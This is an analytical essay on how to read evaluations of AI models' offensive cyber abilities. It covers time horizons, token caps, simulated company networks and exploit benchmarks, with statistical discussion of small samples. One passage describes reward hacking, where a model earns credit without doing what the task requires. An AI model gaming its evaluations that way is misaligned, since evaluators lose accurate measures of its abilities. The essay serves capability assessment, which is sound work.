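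If every human time were too long by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this on METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on LessWrong. METR had treated the average time of people who succeeded as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for the uncertainty in those averages and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

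An error that grows with task length would also distort the doubling time. If experts overestimate how long the longest tasks take but judge the short ones correctly, the newest models, the ones that solve long tasks, would have inflated horizons. Progress would then look faster than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data.

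The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, and beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian studied METR's tasks, not AISI's, but AISI's 16-minute figure for Sonnet 4.5 falls between 2 and 30 minutes. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, some of the rapid growth in 2025 may have required less improvement in skill than the doubling time suggests. This would not explain Mythos Preview's success on tasks of eight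 hours or more.

Earlier hacking estimates had even weaker data. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists the limits of the first study: models got one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and the long tasks all came from capture-the-flag competitions. That study estimated the best models' 50% horizon at 6 minutes in mid-2025. Its five-month doubling time is close to AISI's later result, but its horizons are probably too uncertain to compare with those from other studies.

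### When models pass nearly everything

A test is saturated when the best models pass so much of it that their scores no longer show how good they are. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 saturated AISI's suite. Even with the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours.

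This seems to conflict with the 73% that Mythos Preview scored on expert tasks. Part of the explanation may be that AISI used a newer, better-performing version of the model for the time horizon work. A task's length also doesn't determine how much expertise it requires, since a long task can be mostly routine work and a short one may require an insight that only a specialist would have. AISI acknowledges that AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and that they easily complete others that people find hard.

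A saturated test can still give a lower limit for a model's horizon, but no useful upper limit. The horizon is the point where the fitted success curve drops to 80%, and the test cannot locate that point if the model has not started failing. One would expect a model to pass six long tasks whether its horizon was a day, a week or a month.

The logistic formula shows how little six passes reveal. For simplicity, suppose that all six tasks take 12 hours, that a model either reliably solves a task or reliably fails it, and that its success rate falls with length as steeply as GPT-5's did. Its chance of passing all six would then be:

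| True 80% horizon | Chance of passing all six tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2% |
| 12 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 45% |
| 96 hours | 76% |

Six passes almost rule out a horizon of one hour but are quite compatible with 12 hours or 96, and a longer horizon fits the result even better. This is why AISI's error bars for the two models extend so far upward, and why nobody can use the suite to tell how far above the old trend the models are.

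METR reached a similar limit slightly earlier. It estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and some that it cannot, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

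The wide intervals are no reason to assume the true figures are low. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra considered that prediction far too conservative, and the working-week estimate in METR's November update supports this view.

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive because someone has to pay experts to spend days on each one. METR's November suite includes longer tasks than before. But changing the tasks can also change the results. When METR expanded its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The models were the same, and the main change was to the tasks. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

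### Token budgets

AISI can calculate horizons for the latest models only because it caps their tokens. Without the cap, AISI found, the models succeed so often that there is no drop in their success rate to fit a curve to. The cap understates what the models can do, but AISI accepts this so that it can compare every model under the same conditions.

Scores under a token cap understate a model's ability because a model working on a hard problem uses up tokens reading command output, trying ideas that fail and writing out its reasoning. If it reaches the limit before it finds the flag, the attempt scores zero, however close it was. For example, GPT-5.5 failed at least once on one of the six longest tasks with the cap, but it solved that task on every attempt when AISI removed the cap.

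AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from higher token limits, probably because older ones get stuck and waste the extra tokens. A fixed cap therefore holds back the newest models most and makes horizons appear to rise more slowly than they would with larger budgets. Considering the cap alone, AISI's figure of 4.7 months is more likely to be too long than too short.

The token budget may matter less when comparing models of similar strength. In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, then repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task. It matched each open-weight model with the same closed models as before.

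### Elicitation

Testers can also underestimate a model's ability by giving it poor tools or instructions. AISI uses a simple harness for its narrow tasks, which it says lowers success rates. METR does more to adapt its setup to each model. It first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses among several harnesses and fixes failures unrelated to the model's skill. It then runs the main test, with six attempts per task, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens.

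METR's switch from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect gave a rough idea of how much a harness can affect results. On the same tasks, the estimated horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes with Vivaria to 78 with Inspect, while Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Much of this could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap widely, but METR concluded that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher with Vivaria. Both harnesses were competent and general-purpose, so the comparison does not show how much a specialised harness could add.

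Attackers and competitors may put in far more effort than a tester who has many models to evaluate. In the hacking contests described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, one team had spent about 500 hours developing its harness. Another participant spent 17 hours, mostly adjusting prompts, for example to stop the model from guessing the flag.

How people use a model can matter as much as the harness. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that most novices, and even many technically trained people, could not solve harder capture-the-flag tasks in eight hours with the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve all of these tasks with agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The models also improved in the meantime, so better tools account for only part of the change. Still, a tester who only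 asked a chatbot for advice would have badly underestimated what the same kind of model could do with a terminal.

Weak elicitation and small budgets make scores too low, but reward hacking, in which a model gets credit without doing what the task was meant to require, can make them too high. METR searches its runs for reward hacking automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs before it publishes a horizon. In hacking tasks, reward hacking is harder to distinguish from legitimate solutions, because finding an unintended way in is a large part of the skill. A model that reaches the flag through a mistake in the test setup may have shown real ability, but not the one the task was supposed to measure.

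## Reading results from simulated company networks

In a cyber range, a model has to decide where to look, use what it learned on one machine when it reaches another, and notice when an approach has failed. Narrow cyber tasks mostly leave these abilities untested. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces a publicly available set of ranges, says earlier tests typically did not require a system to break in from outside, establish a foothold, explore the network and take over several machines in one run. The paper concluded in June that AI systems were not yet reliable at whole attacks. Two OpenAI models released in the autumn have since made that conclusion out of date, at least on AISI's networks.

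A model that can recover from mistakes is much more likely to finish a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has an 80% chance of getting each step right on a single try. If one failure ends the attack, the model's chance of finishing is 0.8^32, or less than 0.1%. If the model can try each step up to three times, its chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%, and its chance of finishing rises to about 77%, even though it is no more skilled at any step. This assumes that the model notices each failure, that a failed try does no lasting damage, and that each retry still has an 80% chance of success. In practice, a model may repeat the same mistake until it runs out of tokens.

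Two models with similar scores on single tasks can perform very differently on a range. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that in September tests GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on individual network attack challenges and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

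AISI had two ranges in spring 2026. One was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. According to The Decoder, AISI groups the steps under nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, or less than 40 minutes per step on average. The best models were already completing single tasks that take an expert much longer than that, so much of the difficulty probably comes from the length of the sequence.

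The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The attack has 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed it in none of its 10 attempts. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI found that it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure gives little information about how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

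In May, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI commented that capability can jump noticeably without a new model being released. Having two checkpoints complicates version A of the forecast, in which an open-weight model has to match the closed frontier of spring 2026, because "Mythos Preview" could mean either one. Most of the spring forecasts came before the May results, so the forecasters probably meant the April checkpoint.

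The same May update gives GPT-5.5 a score of 3 of 10 on The Last Ones, compared with 2 of 10 in the first reports. The Decoder, describing AISI's chart, calls the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so the higher figure may come from a different version. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Three months earlier, no model had completed it.

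### Average steps and full solves

AISI publishes the number of attempts at The Last Ones that reached the end and the average number of steps completed. Readers need both. A model that always stops after step 16 would have the same average as one that completes all 32 steps in half of its attempts and fails at the first step in the rest. Only the second ever takes over the network, which would make it far more useful to an attacker.

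Combining the two figures also shows how far a model got when it failed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its first 10 attempts, or about 220 in total. Its three complete runs account for 96 of these, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. Opus 4.6 averaged 16. So when Mythos Preview failed, it got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6, and most of the gap between their averages came from the three complete runs.

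The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps by July. These are probably the two models that completed 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. If so, their seven failed runs averaged 22 steps, and failed runs were getting further as well as becoming less common.

The steps vary in difficulty, so completing 22 of 32 doesn't mean completing 69% of an attack. They mark events along a route that AISI planned, and one step may need only a quick look at a file while the next needs hours of analysis. A model can complete several easy steps and then get stuck on a hard one, so averages tend to cluster just before the hard steps. A small improvement in skill that gets a model past a hard step may add many more to its score, while a larger improvement elsewhere may add none. An increase from 16 steps to 22 therefore doesn't mean that a model has become 38% better at hacking.

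Steps on different ranges are even harder to compare. The checkpoint that averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones could not finish the 7 steps of Cooling Tower. The number of steps also doesn't measure harm. A company might lose its most valuable data halfway along a route, or lose nothing important until the last step.

The average number of steps completed is still useful for weaker models. A model that never finishes scores zero full solves whether it stops at step 3 or step 30, and only the average shows the difference. As models improve, the average becomes less informative because it cannot rise above 32. The number of full solves is then a better measure of dependability, and once the best models solve a range nearly every time, testers need a harder one.

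### Zero Energy

AISI predicted this in April, when it wrote that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not separate the most capable models. It then built several harder ranges in consultation with NCSC, including the Doing Life ranges, which matter mainly for the comparison with open-weight models. The hardest is Zero Energy, for which AISI published the first results on 1 December.

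According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range was built to test whether a model could find and exploit its own way through a company network that experts had designed with likely threats in mind, and in which nobody had planted a route. AISI built the range with the US security company SpecterOps, and NCSC helped review its security design. The work took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

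The Last Ones has a planted route, so its builders know that a solution exists, and a failure always reflects some shortcoming in the model or its setup. Zero Energy has no planted route, so a failure could have meant that the network had no practical way through. A success there is more impressive because the model had to find a weakness that the designers had not planted. Zero Energy also has no planned list of steps to count, so AISI's headline result is whether the model reached the goal.

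The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate parts, for corporate work, network management, and research and development. The company's protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, security software on individual machines, and measures against tampering with internal traffic. The models started with access to the network but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part and gave them no other guidance.

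| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. For all of these results, the models' cyber safeguards were disabled, the network had no active defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a foothold inside the network.

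The configuration mistake matters most for interpreting the solves. AISI had intended the models to work their way in from outside, but the mistake let them reach internal systems from the start. They still had no login details, and AISI treats this starting position as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got in. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence that they could have broken into this one. The Last Ones has the same limitation by design. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately.

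Zero Energy had automatic protection but no people or AI systems watching for intruders and responding to them, so the runs do not show whether the models could have stayed unnoticed or kept their access. In Irregular's evasion challenges, which presumably test the ability to avoid detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the large improvement on Zero Energy may not extend to stealth.

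Some of the network's technical protection was also weaker than it could have been. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features that did not work well with its virtual machines, and the systems had only the security updates available before September 2026. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI's range was also hardened, but the two testers may mean different things by the word. Without a common target, it is impossible to say how much of the difference in their results comes from the networks and how much from the testing methods.

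The result is harder to generalise because Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. Most organisations now use cloud services to manage identities and security, so AISI describes a fully on-premises network as unusual. A larger, messier network would give an attacker more to navigate, but it would probably also contain more mistakes to exploit.

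Lack of internet access also limited the models, and AISI thinks they might have done better with a more capable harness, a larger budget or a person guiding them. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. The same applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI says might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI did not study how much the models would add to a human attacker's abilities.

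The models' methods surprised AISI as much as their success rate. According to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI said that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools when needed. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. This may be partly because those ranges gave models less reason to do research, since a planted route rewards recognising a known weakness. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network as the Astra models and never solved it, so the range cannot be the whole explanation.

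AISI also said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its Preparedness Framework. One of OpenAI's criteria is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy fits that description much better than The Last Ones does, though a target with nobody defending it is arguably only partly hardened.

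NCSC responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Some news reports contrasted the five months people spent building the range with the five hours the model needed to attack it. Thesis9 rightly objects that building a network is a different task from attacking one, so the comparison does not show how long human attackers would have taken. AISI could not say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

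The models' release dates give a better idea of the pace. GPT-6 Astra began its phased release on 3 September, about ten weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol first appeared. In that time, OpenAI's models went from solving none of their runs to solving all of them. Any measure of how long open-weight models take to reach the same level should start from 3 September, not December, when AISI published the results.

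### How much ten attempts can show

A model that solves a range in 3 of 10 attempts may have a true success rate above or below 30%. The true rate could be, for example, 15% with a lucky result or 50% with an unlucky one. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is

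P(k) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would happen only 2.5% of the time. For 3 of 10, that means

1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) = 0.025

which gives a p of about 0.07. The upper end is the value at which a result as bad as the observed one, or worse, would happen 2.5% of the time. Setting P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) to 0.025 gives about 0.65.

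The calculation is easier when a model succeeds on every attempt or fails on every attempt. For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the lower end of the interval is the value of p for which p^12 = 0.025, about 0.74. For 0 successes in 10 attempts, the upper end is the value for which (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, about 0.31.

| Result | 95% interval | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% | Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones |
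| 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% | GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, first report |
| 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% | Mythos Preview (April) and GPT-5.5 (May) on The Last Ones; Mythos Preview (May) on Cooling Tower |
| 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% | Mythos Preview (May) on The Last Ones |
| 11 of 11 | 72 to 100% | GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy |
| 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |

The intervals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 overlap almost completely, so these results don't support ranking one above the other. The improvement between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview is less certain than the doubling from 3 solves to 6 suggests. Two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small samples. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one could not, and this makes a real improvement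 more likely.

Even the gap between Mythos Preview's three solves and Opus 4.6's none could be due to chance, since two equally capable models would produce a gap that large about 21% of the time. The case that Mythos Preview was better also depends on its higher average number of steps and its results on narrow tasks.

This matters for version A of the forecast. The Mythos Preview of April solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. By the usual 5% standard, Fisher's test finds no significant difference between that and any result from 0 to 8 of 10. Another model would need at least 9 solves in 10 attempts for the solves alone to show that it was better, and even 0 solves would not show that it was worse. The open-weight Kimi K3 solved it in 1 of 10 attempts in July, so its solves could not settle whether it had caught up. Testers would need roughly 40 attempts per model to have a good chance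 of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%.

On Zero Energy, the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra is far too large to put down to luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the chance that it would have all three failures and GPT-6.2 Astra all twelve successes would be 1 in 455 if the models were equally good. Success rates on this test do not separate the two Astra models, because both succeeded every time. GPT-6 Astra lost a twelfth run to an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model, but even if that run counted as a failure, the interval for 11 of 12 would still start at about 62%. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper, with median time and cost well under half of GPT-6 Astra's.

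The low end of an interval may be less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can try repeatedly. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time. With a 7% chance, the bottom of the interval for 3 successes in 10, it would still do so about half the time. For an attacker with patience and money, whether a model works sometimes or usually therefore matters less than whether it works at all. Ten failures in a row don't establish that a model never works, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%.

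The intervals only account for chance variation between runs on the same network. All of the Zero Energy runs had the same configuration mistake and no defenders, so repeating them would narrow the interval without correcting for either problem. Twelve solves on one network also don't show that a model would solve 74% of similar networks, because the sample includes only one network. AISI considered even the two ranges it had in May too few for estimating time horizons. Testing the Astra models on a second hardened network would be more informative than another dozen runs on Zero Energy.

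## Reading results on finding and exploiting software flaws

A model may be able to cross a simulated network without writing a difficult exploit. To attack well-maintained software, it needs a flaw that the maker or the victim has not yet fixed, and a working exploit for it. Version B of the forecast, that an open-weight model will match the closed frontier of spring 2026 at exploit development, depends on whether open-weight models can produce those exploits.

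### Why a model can be good at one and poor at the other

Many copies of a model can search different parts of a program for flaws, and only one has to succeed. If a single run has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw, a thousand independent runs have about a 63% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). A mediocre model with a large budget can therefore do well. Memory errors, a common type of flaw, are also easy to confirm because standard tools detect them automatically.

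An exploit is a sequence of steps, each depending on the one before. The attacker has to turn an uncontrolled crash into a dependable way of reading or changing the program's memory, then get past the protections designed to prevent this. More attempts help here too, but not if the model lacks the ability to complete one of the steps.

Opus 4.6 could find flaws but rarely exploit them. It had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code in web pages. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the experiment with it.

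Anthropic has since tested newer models in two ways. In the first test, a model receives an entry point into an open-source program, with no hint about its flaws, and must find one and exploit it as far as it can. In the second, it receives known Firefox crashes and must turn them into exploits, with some of the browser's protections removed. Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 and two other models in July 2026 and added Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

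| Model | Open-source programs: found a flaw | Open-source programs: full control | Firefox: working exploits in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 targets | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 targets | 221 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 targets | 245 |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as the two Mythos models but was much worse at exploiting them. The similar discovery rates may partly reflect the test. Anthropic chose about 830 entry points where it already knew that some input would cause a crash, and the three models, which all scored around 80%, may have found nearly everything the test contains. The 38.5% figure for Opus 4.8 is also doubtful. Epoch AI, citing an earlier Anthropic document, gives 61.5%. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them probably counts the failures.

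Anthropic also reads partial scores on the Firefox test as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. This is hard to accept because the models receive the crashes at the start. The partial scores are better evidence that a model can pick out a promising flaw and begin to exploit it.

### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small team spent several weeks using it to look for unknown flaws in real software. The model first ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then examined different files, and another copy screened the results. The model made almost all the discoveries without human help after the first instruction.

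About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash a machine. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total, or several hundred dollars per finding. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw, among others.

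None of the three discoveries that Carlini and colleagues describe in most detail led to a takeover. The OpenBSD flaw only crashes the machine, and they thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The third was in software that runs virtual machines, and Mythos Preview could not write a working exploit for it. The model did write an exploit that gives an outsider full control of machines running FreeBSD, another operating system, and another that combines four flaws to attack a web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues don't say how often such requests failed.

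Anthropic also reported thousands of further flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws by then, so Anthropic withheld the details, and outsiders could not check most of the claim. It published a cryptographic fingerprint of some of the withheld findings, which will let people confirm later that it had them in April.

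The main evidence for the larger number was a manual review of 198 reports, in which security contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. The ratings held up less well in a larger sample. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, which is 69% of the real ones. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but its severity ratings tended to be too high. At those rates, Anthropic still expected its scans of open-source software to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

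Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, a developer of open-weight models could reach the same level without intending to, by building a better coding model.

### Epoch AI's examination of the claims

Epoch AI's June review covered both finding and exploiting flaws. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared the models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development and much better at it than GPT-5.5. Because the intervals overlap, they don't establish on their own that Mythos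 Preview is much better than GPT-5.5, but the ExploitBench results below support that conclusion.

Some people reasonably thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal, because several early benchmarks were close to saturated and some results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. According to Epoch, Anthropic gave its partners the stronger version on 7 April, and that version completed AISI's Cooling Tower range. The stronger version is therefore the better target for versions A and B of the forecast, even though AISI's first published results came from a weaker one.

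Epoch was less sure about discovery. It found that 21 notable organisations published 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its Glasswing partners up to $100 million of free model use, and a sudden increase in searching could have caused much of that rise even with older models. Epoch also cautioned that the partners who praised the model had received free credits.

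One of Anthropic's results avoids part of this problem, because Anthropic gave each model one run on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. The crash counts suggest that Mythos Preview was roughly twice as good at finding flaws in the same number of runs, a much smaller improvement than in exploiting them. But the runs may not have cost the same, and Anthropic designed and scored the test itself.

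The least impressive result came from curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found. Curl may instead have had few flaws left, and one library is weak evidence for either explanation.

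Epoch thought Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. It expected Mythos Preview's practical advantage over them to come mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, both of which save people time.

### Can small models find the same flaws?

Epoch also reports a more direct challenge from the security startup AISLE, which claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If so, much of the capability that alarmed people in April was already available to anyone.

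However, recognising a flaw in code that someone has picked out is easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 1,000 files and one contains a serious flaw. Two models each spot the flaw 90% of the time when shown the right file, so a test that used only that file would score them equally. But one model raises a false alarm on 10% of the clean files and the other on 0.1%. Over the whole program, the first model produces about 100 false alarms, and less than 1% of its reports are real. The second produces about one, and nearly half of its reports are real.

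Anthropic's costs show the same difference. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would find it. A fair estimate of the discovery's cost is therefore closer to the cost of all thousand runs.

This reply weakens AISLE's objection but doesn't refute it. False alarms take little effort to rule out when software can check them, as it can for memory errors. All 112 memory errors that Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox were real. Small models also cost little to run, so an attacker could afford far more attempts. A proper comparison would give a small model $20,000 to search all of OpenBSD, then count the confirmed flaws.

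Anthropic accepts part of the objection. It wrote in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that these models could not exploit flaws as effectively as Mythos Preview.

### How ExploitBench measures exploitation

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives a model a vulnerable version of Chrome's V8 engine, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the model doesn't have to search for the flaw. The model then has 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one tool call. Lee and Brumley limit turns rather than money or time because prices and speeds differ between AI companies.

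The benchmark uses V8 because it is a hard target that runs on billions of devices. Google offers $10,000 to the first person to submit a full exploit for any of the benchmark's 41 flaws. The tests leave V8's usual protections on, including a sandbox that confines the damage from a flaw to a limited area of memory.

The score is based on 16 capabilities, or "flags", in five tiers:

| Tier | What the model has achieved | Flags |
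|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input runs the flawed code | 2 |
| 4 | Its input triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 3 |
| 3 | It can control some memory inside the sandbox | 4 |
| 2 | It can read or change memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | It can redirect the program and finally run any code it likes | 2 |

A program checks every flag, so a model can't get credit by merely claiming success. For example, to show that it can read forbidden memory, an exploit has to return a random secret that the grader has just put there.

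A model that triggers every flaw and exploits none of them would collect 5 of the 16 flags, or 31%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 31% on one version of the flag measure and produced no full exploits. For assessing the risk of attacks, how often a model achieved a full exploit therefore matters more than its flag score.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares reaching the top level, arbitrary code execution, to taking over a whole browser tab. An attacker would usually need to break through another layer of protection to control the rest of the computer.

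### Closed-model scores since May

When Lee and Brumley published the benchmark in May, all eight publicly available models they tested could routinely reach the flawed code and cause crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, on a single flaw, and it needed OpenAI's own coding tool to reach the top. Mythos Preview reached the top on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main version of the test, and on 21 when Cheng and colleagues added a version that encourages the model to continue if it stops early.

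Anthropic supported the benchmark's development and ran the Claude models itself, although Lee and Brumley checked the results. UK AISI and CAISI provided an outside check with their July tests, in which the most capable models reached the top on an average of 20 tasks. That figure is not quite comparable with Mythos Preview's total, which included a flaw if any of several attempts succeeded, because the government testers seem to have counted one attempt per task.

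For version B, the most sensible target is Mythos Preview's 18 tasks, under the same conditions. Matching GPT-5.5 would take only one or two full exploits, which is far too few to represent the best closed model of the spring.

In Anthropic's later tests, each model attempted every flaw five times in each of the two versions, for a total of 410 runs. The average number of flags below comes only from the version with encouragement, but the number of full exploits covers both versions.

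| Model | Average flags out of 16 | Full exploits in 410 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.61 | 222 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same on flags, but Mythos 5 produced a third more full exploits. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 54% of its runs, up from 32% for Mythos 5 about three months earlier.

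In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on the benchmark for that model, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages probably measure flags, because OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 70%, which matches the flag score Anthropic reported for it. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore may not have fully exploited 78.5% of the flaws. GPT-6 Astra's score does mean that it fully exploited all 41, though perhaps not on every attempt.

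Another problem with old flaws is that a model may have seen descriptions of them, or even exploits, during training. One case suggests that memorisation doesn't explain every success. Mythos Preview completed an exploit using an approach that Lee had privately discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about it. This doesn't rule out memorisation in other cases.

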